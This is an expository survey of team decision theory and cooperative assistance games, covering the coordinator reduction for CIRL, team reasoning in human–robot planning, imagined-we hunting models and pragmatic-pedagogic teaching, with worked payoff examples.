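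In Arrow's own example, each manager controls one resource and knows only how much of it they have. Making a product takes one unit of every resource, so the smallest delivery limits output, and anything delivered above that amount goes to waste. Whatever a manager keeps back has a lower value in some other use.

Suppose there are two managers, a unit of the product is worth 1, and a unit kept back is worth 0.25. Each manager's supply is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. Under Arrow's method, both managers deliver everything up to a cap of 0.5. A manager with a supply of 0.8 delivers 0.5 and keeps 0.3, because the other manager will too often have less than 0.8 to match it. The expected total value is about 0.354.

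Arrow points out that in the best policy, each manager's rule must be the best given the other managers' rules, since otherwise changing that one rule would improve the policy. But rules that are each the best given the others don't always form the best policy. If one manager delivers nothing, there is no product whatever the other does, so the other should deliver nothing too. Neither manager can improve on this alone, yet the expected total is only 0.25.

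A set of rules that no member can improve alone is *person-by-person optimal*, the team theorist's version of a Nash equilibrium. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, warn that such a set can perform arbitrarily badly compared with the best one. They trace the person-by-person approach to Marschak and Radner. In one version, the analyst starts by guessing everyone's rules, then replaces each member's rule in turn with the best reply to the others, repeating until no change helps. If the initial guess is that both managers deliver nothing, the procedure stops at once.

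### Left for coffee, right for tea

A very small assistance game has the same problem. The human is equally likely to want coffee or tea, and can signal left or right. The robot sees the signal and serves one of the drinks. Both players get a reward of 1 if it is the drink the human wants and 0 otherwise, whichever signal the human sent.

Each player has four possible rules, apart from random ones. The table gives the expected payoff of every pair.

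| Human's rule | Robot: left means coffee, right means tea | Robot: left means tea, right means coffee | Robot: always coffee | Robot: always tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left for coffee, right for tea** | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Left for tea, right for coffee** | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Always left** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Always right** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Two conventions are each worth 1. If the human instead always signals left and the robot always serves coffee, the result is worth 1/2. Neither can improve this alone, because the robot serves coffee whatever the human signals, and the human's signal gives the robot no information. They could double the result by changing together.

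This trap is easier to escape than matching on Lo in the Hi-Lo game, where a player who switches alone loses. Here the human could start to signal left for coffee and right for tea without losing anything, and a robot that noticed would then gain by responding. But even a tiny penalty for signalling right would discourage the human from doing so, as long as the robot served coffee regardless.

A team reasoner compares all sixteen pairs and rejects every pair worth 1/2. But two pairs are worth 1, so there is no single best pair to select. If each player chooses one of these two conventions at random, they agree half the time and earn 1/2 on average, the same as they would earn without communicating.

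A small asymmetry can solve this problem. Suppose that the human wants coffee 70% of the time and that signalling right reduces the payoff by 0.1. Using left for coffee then gives an expected payoff of 1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.97, and using left for tea gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.93. Team reasoning now selects left for coffee, but best-reply reasoning still doesn't, because a player who expects the other to use left for tea does best by following the same convention.

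### One coordinator in place of two players

Sixteen pairs of rules are easy to compare, but the number of pairs grows very quickly with the size of the problem. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) reduce the work by imagining a coordinator who sees only the information that all the players share. The coordinator gives each player a *prescription*, a rule that assigns an action to each thing the player might privately know. The players then apply their prescriptions.

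They illustrate this with two players who share one yes-or-no observation. Each player also makes a private yes-or-no observation and then chooses between two actions. A complete rule has to cover four combinations of observations, so each player has 2⁴ = 16 possible rules and there are 256 pairs. The coordinator already knows the shared observation, so a prescription only has to cover the two possible private observations. Each player therefore has four possible prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs. The coordinator compares 16 pairs for each of the two values of the shared observation, or 32 in total instead of 256. The result is the same because a pair of complete rules consists of a pair of prescriptions for each value of the shared observation.

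The coordinator has to choose rules because actions it chose directly couldn't depend on the players' private information. In the drinks game, for example, the coordinator doesn't know which drink the human wants. If it simply told the human to signal left, the robot would learn nothing from the signal, so it needs a rule such as "signal left if you want coffee and right if you want tea".

In a CIRL game, θ is the only private information, so the coordinator gives the human a rule that depends on θ and gives the robot an action. Each time step goes as follows.

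1. The coordinator knows the state s and has a belief b, which gives the probability of each value of θ.
2. It chooses a rule d for the human, which assigns an action to every value of θ, and an action aᴿ for the robot.
3. The human applies d to the true θ, and everyone sees the resulting action.
4. The coordinator rules out each value of θ for which d prescribes a different action, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
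5. The world moves to a new state s′, and the coordinator starts the next step with the new belief b′.

The value of being in state s with belief b is

V(s, b) = max Σ_θ b(θ) [ R(s, d(θ), aᴿ; θ) + γ E V(s′, b′) ],

where the maximum is over all choices of d and aᴿ. The first term in the brackets is the immediate reward. The second is the value of what follows, which is higher when the belief b′ is more accurate in ways that affect what the robot should do. In the office-supplies game, this term is the reason for the human to make one of each item and lose a little reward at first. The coordinator needs no separate goal of teaching the robot.

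In the drinks game, the coordinator starts with a belief of 1/2 that the human wants coffee. The rule "left for coffee, right for tea" moves this belief to 1 or 0 before the robot serves a drink, so the rule is worth 1. The rule "always left" leaves the belief at 1/2 and is worth 1/2.

There is now only one decision-maker, who cannot see the whole situation, so the problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard problem for which general algorithms exist. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the hidden state needs to contain only the state of the world and θ. A game with 100 states and 10 values of θ therefore has 1,000 hidden states. In general, when several players each make private observations over time, the hidden state must include all their private histories. CIRL avoids this, which makes it exponentially easier to solve than the general problem.

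Computing both policies together can still be very hard, because at every step the coordinator chooses a rule that gives the human an action for each possible value of θ. If the human has three actions and θ has ten possible values, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such rules.

### What the robot needs to remember

The robot sees everything the coordinator sees, so it can compute the belief b itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that there is an optimal policy pair in which both policies depend on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief about θ, though the human also knows θ itself. The robot can forget how it arrived at its belief because, if two histories lead to the same state and the same belief, any plan has the same expected value after both, so a plan that is best after one is best after the other.

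But the robot's belief depends on which rule the human is following. A left signal means coffee under one convention, tea under the other, and nothing if the human always signals left. So the robot can't learn what the human wants before considering the joint plan.

For the robot's belief to be enough, the human must also play their part in a suitable plan. Nayyar and colleagues point out that in team problems generally, if one player's rule depends on the whole shared history, the other player may need that whole history to predict what the first will do.

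In the example of the two coffee machines, the players have to match and the kitchen machine is better. Suppose the human switches machines every day. To give its best reply, the robot has to remember yesterday's machine, even though this tells it nothing about θ and may have left no trace in the kitchen or the hall. In the best joint plan, both players choose the kitchen machine every day, so the robot has nothing to remember. A robot that gives its best reply to the human's actual policy may therefore need a longer memory than one that follows the best joint plan.

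### The coordinator and the team reasoner

The coordinator and the team reasoner both compare whole combinations of policies, find the best one, and then divide it into a part for each player. They choose the human's policy along with the robot's, instead of starting with a prediction of what the human will do.

The two calculations don't differ just because the coordinator is imaginary. Mahajan and Mannan call the coordinator "fictitious" and use it only to make the method easier to understand. Its calculations need only information that every player has, so each player can do them alone. The human and the robot could each work out the entire plan and then do their own parts, just as team reasoners would.

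The difference is in why the players follow the plan. Nayyar and colleagues call the players in the coordinated system passive because they only apply the prescriptions they receive. In Arrow's version of the team problem, too, the rules are in place before anyone acts. A passive player doesn't need a reason to follow a rule, but team reasoning is supposed to give one to a player who could do something else. That is why Gold and Sugden's argument includes a premise absent from the coordinator's calculation, that both players identify with the group and know that they both do.

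The method therefore fits both readings of the robot. Designers might give the robot its half of the best policy pair because they regard the human and the robot as a team. Or they might do so because they expect the human to follow the other half, which makes the robot's half its best reply. As long as the human keeps to the plan, robots designed for these two reasons can behave identically.

Real people may not follow their part of the optimal pair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that finding this pair is not the same as solving the game, because the reduction assumes that someone can program both players to follow a coordinated policy. They call this "clearly infeasible in reality", though they think the optimal pair might help in training people to be better teachers. They leave open how two independent players could arrive at policies that are best replies to each other. Reaching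 such policies would not guarantee the best pair, since "always left" and "always coffee" are also best replies to each other.

### Choosing between equally good plans

When two plans are equally good, a real coordinator could pick either and tell both players. If the players calculate separately, they also have to break the tie the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this difficulty in a footnote, attribute it to the computer scientist Craig Boutilier, and leave it for future work.

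*Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) discusses two ways for players who share a payoff to coordinate. Someone can impose a convention on them, or they can learn one. In the drinks game, the manufacturer could print "left means coffee" in the manual, or the human and the robot could experiment until they agree.

A tie can also affect the decisions that come before it. Boutilier (1999), in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, points out that a situation is hard to value if the players may fail to coordinate once they are in it. Suppose the human in the drinks game can make their own drink instead of asking the robot, which is worth 0.8 after subtracting the effort. If the players already have a convention, asking the robot is worth 1. If each player chooses a convention at random, asking is worth only 1/2, and the human should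 make the drink.

The answer changes again if they can learn. Suppose the robot reverses its interpretation after serving a wrong drink, while the human goes on signalling in the same way. Asking the robot is then worth 1/2 on the first day and 1 on every later day. This comes to 1.5 over two days, less than the 1.6 the human gets by making both drinks, but 2.5 over three days, more than the 2.4 from making them all.

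Boutilier's method takes account of this by adding the progress of coordination to the description of the state, for example whether the players have already settled on a convention. They can then decide whether to face a coordination problem or avoid it. The players still need a way of coordinating, which the method then evaluates. In this example, coordination works only because the robot finds out about its mistakes and only one player switches. If both switched after every mistake, they would never agree.

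### Learning a joint plan separately

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show how a human whose preferences change and an assistant that sees its rewards can learn to coordinate over many rounds.

The analysis begins with an idealised *meta-player* who chooses both players' policies before each round. Even this is difficult, because ten possible preferences and five actions for each player give 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, policy pairs. But once the meta-player has chosen the assistant's policy, the human's best policy is easy to find. The assistant's policy fixes its response to each human action, so for each preference the human's best policy picks the action that leads to the highest reward.

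Adding an item to a menu makes less difference when the menu is already long. This property, called *submodularity*, lets the meta-player find a good menu without checking all of them. An efficient algorithm can therefore reach 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best reward, minus a shortfall, here called *regret*, that becomes negligible per round as the game goes on.

They show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share by using a game in which the human's actions are only signals. For example, the human might have k buttons and the robot might be able to make many drinks, each of which satisfies some of the human's possible preferences. The best joint plan assigns a drink to each button so that the k drinks satisfy as many preferences as possible. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best result in problems of this kind is NP-hard, so there is probably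 no efficient way to do it. Finding the best policies was already known to be NP-hard for team problems in general, a result that *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* credits to Tsitsiklis and Athans.

This limit applies to the meta-player as well, so it is unrelated to coordination. It is also a problem for team reasoning, because Gold and Sugden's argument requires common knowledge of which profile is best, and in a large game both players may be unable to find out.

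The two players can then learn separately, without the meta-player. The human privately runs the meta-player's algorithm, which produces a policy for each player, and follows the human's policy as if the assistant were following the other. The assistant doesn't need to know this. It keeps a separate record for each human action and learns which response earns the most reward. In the drinks game, the human might choose left to mean coffee. The robot would try both drinks after each signal and learn that coffee is usually the correct response to left. The tie between the two conventions isn't a problem, because the human picks one and the robot adapts to it. The players also can't stay stuck with an uninformative signal, because that would earn only 50% of the best possible reward in the long run, and the method guarantees 63%.

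This works only if the human changes plans rarely and the assistant adapts quickly when they do. Over T rounds, the human's algorithm changes its plan roughly √T times. An assistant tracking a target that changes p times has a regret of roughly √(Tp). Substituting √T for p gives a total regret of about T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms and the numbers of actions.

A shared map, the code that the players can agree on beforehand, speeds this up. When the human's plan changes, the human can use the map to spell out the assistant's new policy, which the assistant can adopt without further experiments. This reduces the regret to about √T, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the average regret per round then takes about four times as many rounds, compared with about sixteen times as many without the map. Whether players can achieve the faster rate without agreeing on anything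 in advance is an open question.

These guarantees also assume that the sequence of preferences does not depend on how the players act. Suppose instead that an adversary chooses each preference after studying the history of play, and that there are three possible preferences but only two signals. The best fixed pair would have been right in at least two thirds of the rounds, but the adversary can ensure that separate learners are right in at most half on average. A meta-player could avoid this by randomly choosing, in each round, which two preferences the signals stand for, so that each preference has a two-thirds chance of being one of them. Separate players can't do this, because they make their random choices independently.

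The assistant in these results is an individual learner. It has no concept of a team and never looks for the best policy pair, yet it comes to play its part in a good one. The human does the joint reasoning, choosing a plan for both players by simulating the meta-player. Few people could follow that algorithm, and the assistant also needs to see the rewards, which a robot in an ordinary CIRL game does not. The results therefore show that a robot can do well without team reasoning if it receives this feedback and the human plans for both players, but not that two players who each consider only their own best reply would do equally well.

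## Robots that plan from a group plan

A robot could also do the joint reasoning itself, instead of leaving it to the human. The philosopher Raul Hakli makes the most direct proposal for such a robot in *Cooperative Human–Robot Planning with Team Reasoning* (2016). The robot would look for the best plan for the human and itself together, then work out its own part from that plan. Hakli describes the method as a sketch and did not build it, but cognitive scientists have since built and tested models that work similarly.

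### The tower of bricks

In Hakli's example, a human and a robot want to build a tower of bricks with a pyramid on top. To begin, one of them has to place a brick in the middle of the table while the other waits. Both can reach every brick, and each would like to save effort. The human's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Robot takes the brick | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Human takes the brick** | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |
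| **Human waits** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The human does better by waiting whatever the robot does, getting 4 instead of 0 if the robot takes the brick and 2 instead of 1 if the robot waits. The same holds for the robot, so both wait and nobody builds anything. No other single outcome would be better for both, but if they took turns, each would average 2.5 instead of 2.

Since the two share a goal, it seems natural to give them a common payoff. Hakli supposes they agree that whoever is nearer the brick should take it, because that costs the pair least. Here the human is nearer, and each cell now shows the payoff that both receive:

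| | Robot takes the brick | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Human takes the brick** | 0 | 4 |
| **Human waits** | 3 | 2 |

There are now two equilibria, one in which only the human takes the brick and one in which only the robot does. The human should take it if the probability that the robot will take it is below 2/5, and the robot should take it if the probability that the human will take it is below 1/5. Each has to predict what the other will do, so best-reply reasoning is circular again. A team reasoner concludes that the pair does best if the human takes the brick and the robot waits, so each does its part.

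This game is harder than Hi-Lo for players who think only a few steps ahead. Level-1 players, who assume their partner chooses at random, both wait. The human expects 2.5 from waiting and 2 from reaching for the brick, while the robot expects 3 from waiting and 1.5 from reaching. Level-2 players expect a Level-1 partner to wait, so both reach for the brick and get 0. In Hi-Lo, Level-1 and Level-2 players all choose Hi.

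The shared payoffs also contain more information than the private ones. The private payoffs add up to 5 whichever of the two takes the brick, so only the further judgement about distance makes one plan better. Hakli leaves open how a group should arrive at its payoffs, but suggests that designers could supply them or the members could negotiate. In an assistance game, the human's reward function determines the payoffs.

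### From actions to plans

Hakli extends team reasoning from single actions to whole plans. In *I-mode planning*, each agent first makes a plan for itself that contributes to the shared goal, and the agents then adjust their plans until they fit together. Hakli puts existing methods of "human-aware" robot planning in this category, because they plan only for the robot and treat the human's likely actions as an input. *We-mode planning* starts from the group's plan instead:

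1. The agents agree on how to evaluate plans and on which plans are acceptable, unless someone has already settled this for them.
2. They find the best plan and commit to it. They may begin with an outline, fill it in, and then divide up the tasks.
3. Each agent derives its own part from the group plan.
4. Each works out the details of its part, taking care that it still fits with the others.
5. Each carries out its part while watching the others, and helps or replans when necessary.

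The agents can carry out step 2 separately, provided they use the same evaluation function and search the same set of plans in the same way. They can't examine every possible plan, because there are infinitely many. One of Hakli's suggestions is to try plans with one action, then two, and so on until some plan reaches the goal, and then to compare all the plans of that length. This may miss a better plan that is longer, but both agents will miss it, so their parts will still fit together.

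Replanning can lead the robot to help the human even if it has no separate rule about helping. Suppose the human takes longer than the robot estimated to place a brick. The robot searches again and finds that the best plan is now for it to hold the tower steady while the human places the brick.

The method requires a shared goal and agents who can put their private goals aside. Hakli expects this to be harder for people than for robots, which designers can build for the purpose. Agents who plan separately also need to know the evaluation function, and they must see each other's actions to keep their plans coordinated.

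Even then, the agents sometimes need to communicate. The best plan may specify roles without assigning them, an agent may be unable to complete its part alone, or the agents' searches may end at different plans. They may also need to communicate when plans tie for best. If the human and the robot are both ready to place the last pyramid, either can start, and the other will see this and drop the alternative, as long as one of them visibly moves first. When the tied plans begin with the same action, the agents can put off choosing between them.

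### A real group and a simulated group

Designers can't program the human's half of this method, so Hakli describes two versions of it for human–robot teams. In one, the human and the robot form a real group and decide together how to choose plans. To do this, they need a common language or other interface and a decision-making procedure.

In the other version, the robot simulates a group. It ranks plans for the pair using a function its designers supplied, predicts that the human will do their part of the top-ranked plan, and does its own part. The human doesn't have to agree to anything, or even know that the robot is planning for both of them.

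Gold and Sugden's premise that each member identifies with the group, and that all the members know this, could be true of a real group. The simulating robot relies instead on the assumption that people tend to reason as a team, and the experiments with human players gave this mixed support. The robot uses the group plan to predict what the human will do, and an individual maximiser with the same prediction would act the same way.

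The simulating robot also has to deal with a human who doesn't act as predicted. If the human leaves the first brick on the table, the robot looks for the best plan consistent with what has happened so far, which is to take the brick itself for a payoff of 3. It also adjusts its evaluation function to predict the human better in future. If the human keeps leaving the first brick, the robot might give more weight to the human's effort, until the plan in which the robot takes the brick ranks highest. Hakli leaves the learning algorithm for future work, but mentions training the robot on a person's ratings of their interactions.

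The evaluation function is therefore used both to predict the human and to measure what is good for the pair, and a change that improves one use can damage the other. For example, a human who would prefer to take a brick may wait only because they expect the robot to reach for it. The robot would then learn that the human prefers not to take the brick. In an assistance game, this would be a mistake about θ caused by a mistake about how the human reasons.

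In one existing method for search and rescue, robots let the humans move first and then choose complementary routes around an obstacle. Hakli would also allow a robot to move first, setting off along its own route in the best group plan to signal that it has found one. Robots may be faster at calculating the best joint action, while people may be better at recognising what a partner intends, so in some cases it could be more efficient for the robot to lead and the human to follow.

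But a robot that leads loses some of the evidence it could have learned from. Suppose it wrongly ranks taking the first brick itself above letting the human take it, and reaches for the brick. The human's best reply is to wait, because waiting yields 3 rather than 0. The robot then sees the behaviour it predicted and has no reason to revise its ranking. It would need some other way to discover the mistake, such as asking.

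### Whether the robot needs group intentions

In the talk *Team Reasoning and Group Agency* (2016), Hakli argues that a robot that reasons explicitly about intentions has to represent "our" intentions as well as "mine" and "yours". This requires only individuals who think in terms of a group, not an extra agent.

1. We intend to coordinate.
2. We coordinate if we both choose Hi or both choose Lo.
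3. We prefer both choosing Hi.
4. Therefore we will both choose Hi, and so I will choose Hi.

Suppose we replace the first premise with one in Bratman's style, that you and I each intend that we coordinate. Hakli argues that the conclusion no longer follows, because there is no longer a "we" that can choose between outcomes. Each of us can choose Hi or Lo, but neither can choose a pair of actions.

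Individualists such as the philosopher Kirk Ludwig reply that individuals' intentions are enough. In one version that Hakli considers, each player intends that the pair maximise its payoff, and the only way to do this is for both to choose Hi. Hakli accepts this reasoning but doesn't count it as team reasoning, because it only identifies a necessary means to an end. Hakli also thinks it is rarely useful, because people intend to reach goals, which can usually be reached in several ways, rather than to maximise functions.

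An assistance game may be one of the exceptions, because its designers give the robot a function to maximise. If so, the robot could work out its part in the best plan without attributing intentions to a group.

### Inferring who is on a team

Hakli's robot assumes that the human is on its team. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) models an observer who has to infer who is on whose team from how people move. Its *composable team hierarchies* combine two ways of planning. An agent using *best response* treats the other agents' policies as fixed. An agent using *joint planning* imagines a single "team-agent" that controls every member and maximises the sum of their rewards, then carries out its own part. The two can be nested, as when A chooses the best response to B and C, believing that they are planning jointly against A.

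The observer starts with a probability for each possible arrangement and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(arrangement | actions) ∝ P(arrangement) × Πₜ P(actionₜ | stateₜ, arrangement).

An action is more probable under an arrangement if it is a better choice for someone planning in that way. For instance, a hunter is much more likely to walk past a nearby hare to block a stag's escape if the hunter is planning jointly with somebody on the other side of the stag.

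Shum and colleagues tested the model on nine short scenes with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare was worth 1 point to the hunter who caught it. A stag was worth 20 points, shared among the hunters who caught it, but at least two hunters had to enter its square at the same moment. At three moments in each scene, 37 participants rated whether each pair of hunters was cooperating. The model's judgements correlated at 0.90 with the participants' average ratings. One move was often enough to reveal a team. When a hunter turned away at the last minute to catch a hare, the participants' ratings and the model's judgements both changed.

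When participants predicted the hunters' next moves, the model's predictions correlated with theirs at 0.74, compared with 0.38 for a model that used only best responses. This suggests that people readily interpret others as planning jointly, which would make a robot that did so easier to understand. The result doesn't show how people plan when they are the hunters.

The hunters in these scenes also had separate rewards. A hunter who plans jointly therefore differs from one who doesn't both in maximising the sum of the rewards and in planning for everyone. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. In an assistance game the human and the robot already share a reward, so a robot that plans jointly would differ only in planning for everyone.

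### Hunting with an imagined "we"

Some related models give the players a shared reward from the start. In an *imagined we* model, each agent reasons as if one mind controlled the whole group. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021) emphasises that no such mind exists. Each agent imagines its own version of it, and the versions may differ. Every team member is in the same position as Hakli's simulating robot.

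*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) applies the idea to a robot that takes instructions from a human. It models the two as a single mind with a shared goal and a joint plan, and the robot infers what "we" want from what both have done and what the human has said. This model makes more sense from the robot's side, because a member of an imagined group may not know the group's goal, much as the robot in an assistance game is uncertain about θ. It seems odd from the human's side, because a human who already shared a mind with the robot would not need to tell it the plan.

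Tang, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting*, compared hunters of this kind with hunters that only shared a reward. Three hunters chased one, two or four prey around a screen. The prey were faster, so the hunters had to work together, and all three received a point whenever any of them touched one. An imagined-we hunter repeats three steps:

1. It holds a probability for each prey being the one that "we" are hunting, and uses these probabilities to pick one at random.
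2. It works out what all three hunters should do to catch that prey, and makes its own move.
3. It sees how all three moved, and raises the probability of the prey that best explains their moves.

The reward-sharing hunters learned by trial and error. Each predicted what the others would do and chose its own action, without representing a common target. When there was only one prey, the two kinds of hunter used the same policy, so any difference between them had to come from the choice of prey.

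Thirty-three people also played in 11 teams of three, without communicating. Their total reward was higher with four prey than with one or two. The imagined-we hunters' reward did not change significantly as the number of prey grew, while the reward-sharing hunters' reward fell with each increase, even though the researchers had trained them separately for each number of prey. People also had the largest share of long touches, which suggest that the hunters had cornered the prey. The imagined-we hunters had the second largest share, and the reward-sharing hunters had the smallest.

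The evidence that imagined-we teams kept to one target is less consistent. With two prey, imagined-we teams concentrated their touches on a single prey the most, and reward-sharing teams did so the least. But with four prey, Tang and colleagues report that reward-sharing teams concentrated their touches the most, which does not fit the paper's conclusion that these teams were worse at agreeing on a target.

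A fuller study, *Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an “Imagined We”* (2025), had people play live alongside the models. It found that the imagined-we hunters could cooperate with people, while the reward-sharing hunters could not. The recordings published with the paper include two games with four prey. In one, an imagined-we hunter switches targets and then settles on the prey that its two human partners are chasing. In the other, two people chase the same prey while a reward-sharing hunter keeps following a different one. One of the people eventually gives up, and all three end up chasing different prey.

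These results show that hunters can share a reward completely and still fail to act as a team. They are weaker evidence that joint planning solves the problem, because the imagined-we hunters also inferred which prey the others were after, and the reward-sharing hunters had no explicit way to do this. A hunter that planned individually, but made the same inference and joined the chase most likely to succeed, might have done as well.

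Planning for the whole team can also be too rigid. The imagined-we model always sends all three hunters after one prey. Tang and colleagues suggest that people did better with four prey because two people could sometimes control one prey while the third went after another.

### Telling the two kinds of robot apart

In the tower example, a designer could test a robot by moving the brick. Suppose the human has been nearer to the first brick ten times and has taken it every time, while the robot waited. The designer now puts the brick nearer the robot, which swaps the payoffs of 4 and 3. A robot that starts from the group plan takes the brick immediately, whereas one that predicts the human from past behaviour expects the human to take it again and waits. If the human also waits, the pair gets 2. Only the first few trials after the change are informative, because the waiting robot will soon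 learn from its mistake.

Another test is to have the human stop halfway through the task. Tang and colleagues cite experiments in which toddlers as young as 18 months tried to re-engage an adult who had stopped cooperating, while human-reared chimpanzees carried on alone. A robot with a plan for both partners can suggest the human's next action, as Hakli proposes. A robot that only responds to the human's behaviour has no such plan, although it might still prompt the human if it predicted that prompting would raise the reward.

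Whether these tests detect best-reply reasoning depends on how the robot predicts the human. A best-reply robot that predicts the human by calculating the best joint plan would also take the brick as soon as the designer moved it. To distinguish this robot from a team reasoner, the designer needs a human who predictably fails to do their part, such as one who always waits even when nearer to the brick. A best-reply robot that knows this takes the brick and earns 3, while a robot that rigidly does its part in the best plan waits and earns 2. Hakli's robot would wait at first and take the brick once it saw that the human was not going to. After revising its evaluation function to predict this human, it would take the brick straight away, like the best-reply robot.

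## How the human teaches and the robot interprets

In the paperclips and staples example, the human gave up a little reward at first so that the robot would make the right items later. The game has no rule about teaching, but as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the shared reward is enough to give the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

If the human is teaching, the robot should take this into account. A *literal* robot interprets the human's actions as if the human were only doing the task, while a *pragmatic* robot interprets them as chosen partly to inform it. "Pragmatic" comes from linguistics, where pragmatics is the study of what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. Someone who says "I ate some of the biscuits" usually conveys that they didn't eat all of them, because otherwise they would have said so. A pragmatic robot makes similar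 inferences from what the human could have done but didn't. The human is called *pedagogic* if they choose actions partly to inform the robot, and *literal* if they act as if no robot were learning.

### The pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium

The best way to teach depends on how the robot will interpret each action, but the correct interpretation depends on how the human teaches. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, therefore look for a way of teaching and a way of interpreting that fit each other. They adapt a model of human teaching by the psychologists Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths. The teacher in that model wants the learner to believe the truth, whereas the human in the version for assistance games only wants the task to go well, and so teaches only when a better-informed robot would help.

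The solution has four parts. In this version of the game, the human sees the robot's action before choosing their own.

1. Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the total reward the pair can expect from state s if they take the actions aᴴ and aᴿ now, when the robot's belief is b and the true parameter is θ.
2. The human chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ). If β is 0, the human chooses at random. As β grows, the human chooses the best action more and more reliably.
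3. The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, b′(θ) ∝ P(aᴴ | θ) b(θ), using the probabilities from part 2.
4. The robot chooses the action with the highest expected Q under its belief.

Q now depends on itself, because it includes the future reward, which depends on the robot's new belief b′, which depends on the human's probabilities, which depend on Q. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the last step of the game, and at each step find values of Q and b′ that are consistent with each other. The result is a *pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium*.

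They illustrate it with a human and a robot who cook together. Soup and salad both need tomatoes and toasted bread, but only salad needs spinach. The human wants soup, but the robot at first believes the human wants salad. On the second turn the human does nothing. A pragmatic robot reasons that a human who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it concludes that the human wants soup and helps make it. A literal robot does not reach this conclusion. The human acts the same way with both robots, so the difference in outcome comes entirely from how the robots interpret the human's behaviour.

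In a larger version with four recipes, Fisac and colleagues calculated how often the pair would make the right one:

| Human's choices | Literal human and literal robot | Pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching hardly helps when the human's choices are very noisy, because the robot can't distinguish a hint from a mistake. In every case the human behaves as the robot expects, so these figures show what the pair gains at equilibrium, not how they would reach it.

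### Computing the human's reply to each plan

With three human actions and ten values of θ, the coordinator described earlier has to consider 59,049 rules for the human. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues avoid this in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) by using the fact that the human knows θ. As with the meta-player, once the robot's plan is fixed, an algorithm can find the human's best action for each value of θ separately, which takes 30 calculations.

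This shortcut loses nothing, because in a common-payoff game the human's best reply to a robot plan is also the best that the pair can do with that plan. If V is the value of a policy pair, then

max over πᴿ of [ max over πᴴ of V(πᴴ, πᴿ) ] = max over all pairs of V(πᴴ, πᴿ).

With two recipes, the standard method took 4.4 seconds and the new one took 0.07 seconds. With three, the times were 395 seconds and 0.11 seconds. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved a game with six in 0.3 seconds. The new method also works for humans who make mistakes, as long as the probability of each action depends on its Q-value.

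The equation means that a robot doesn't need to think of itself as part of a team to find the best joint plan. It will find that plan if it maximises its own expected payoff and assumes that the human will give the best reply to whatever plan it adopts. But the human can only reply to the robot's plan if they know what it is. In the drinks game, the search could end at either of the two conventions, and the robot would still need to let the human know which one.

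Malik and colleagues also describe how the human teaches. A sandwich needs one meat and two bread, and soup needs one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. The robot starts by preparing meat. A literal human might then prepare bread whether they want a sandwich or soup, which leaves the robot unsure. In the joint solution, the human prepares tomatoes if they want soup and does nothing if they want a sandwich. Doing nothing serves only as a signal, but if each player has two turns, they can still make the sandwich, because it needs three units and they can prepare four. Preparing bread would also signal a sandwich if the robot knew that anyone who wanted soup would start with tomatoes.

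In simulations with four recipes and perfectly rational humans, a pedagogic human got the right recipe every time, even with a literal robot that expected a rational expert. A literal human succeeded only about 70% of the time with either kind of robot. Teaching mattered more than interpretation, the reverse of the soup and salad example.

Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study to see whether people teach in this way. Twelve participants cooked with a pragmatic robot and a literal one on a computer. Overall, the pragmatic robot was only marginally better at making the right recipe. It was clearly better when there were five possible recipes, but not when there were two, three or four. Ten of the twelve participants preferred it. The researchers had told participants which robot expected to be taught, and this could have encouraged them to teach it. However, many said they had behaved similarly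 with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible.

### A limit on what a literal robot can learn

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example in which a literal robot can't learn what the human wants, however rational the human is. The two are building one of two shapes from four blocks and have already put one block on top of another. The wide shape needs both of the remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places a block, then the robot places the last one. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1:

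| | Robot places at the side | Robot places on top |
|---|---|---|
| **Human places at the side** | Wide: 2, Tall: 0 | Wide: 0, Tall: 2 |
| **Human places on top** | Wide: 0, Tall: 2 | Wide: −2, Tall: 0 |

A literal human who wants the wide shape always places a block at the side. One who wants the tall shape can do either first, and so chooses each half the time. Let b be the robot's prior probability that the human wants the wide shape. If the human places a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

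P(wide | side) = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b).

If b is 0.2, this is 0.4/1.2 = 1/3. The literal robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain that the human wants the tall shape and completes it by placing a block at the side. A human who wants the wide shape therefore cannot get it.

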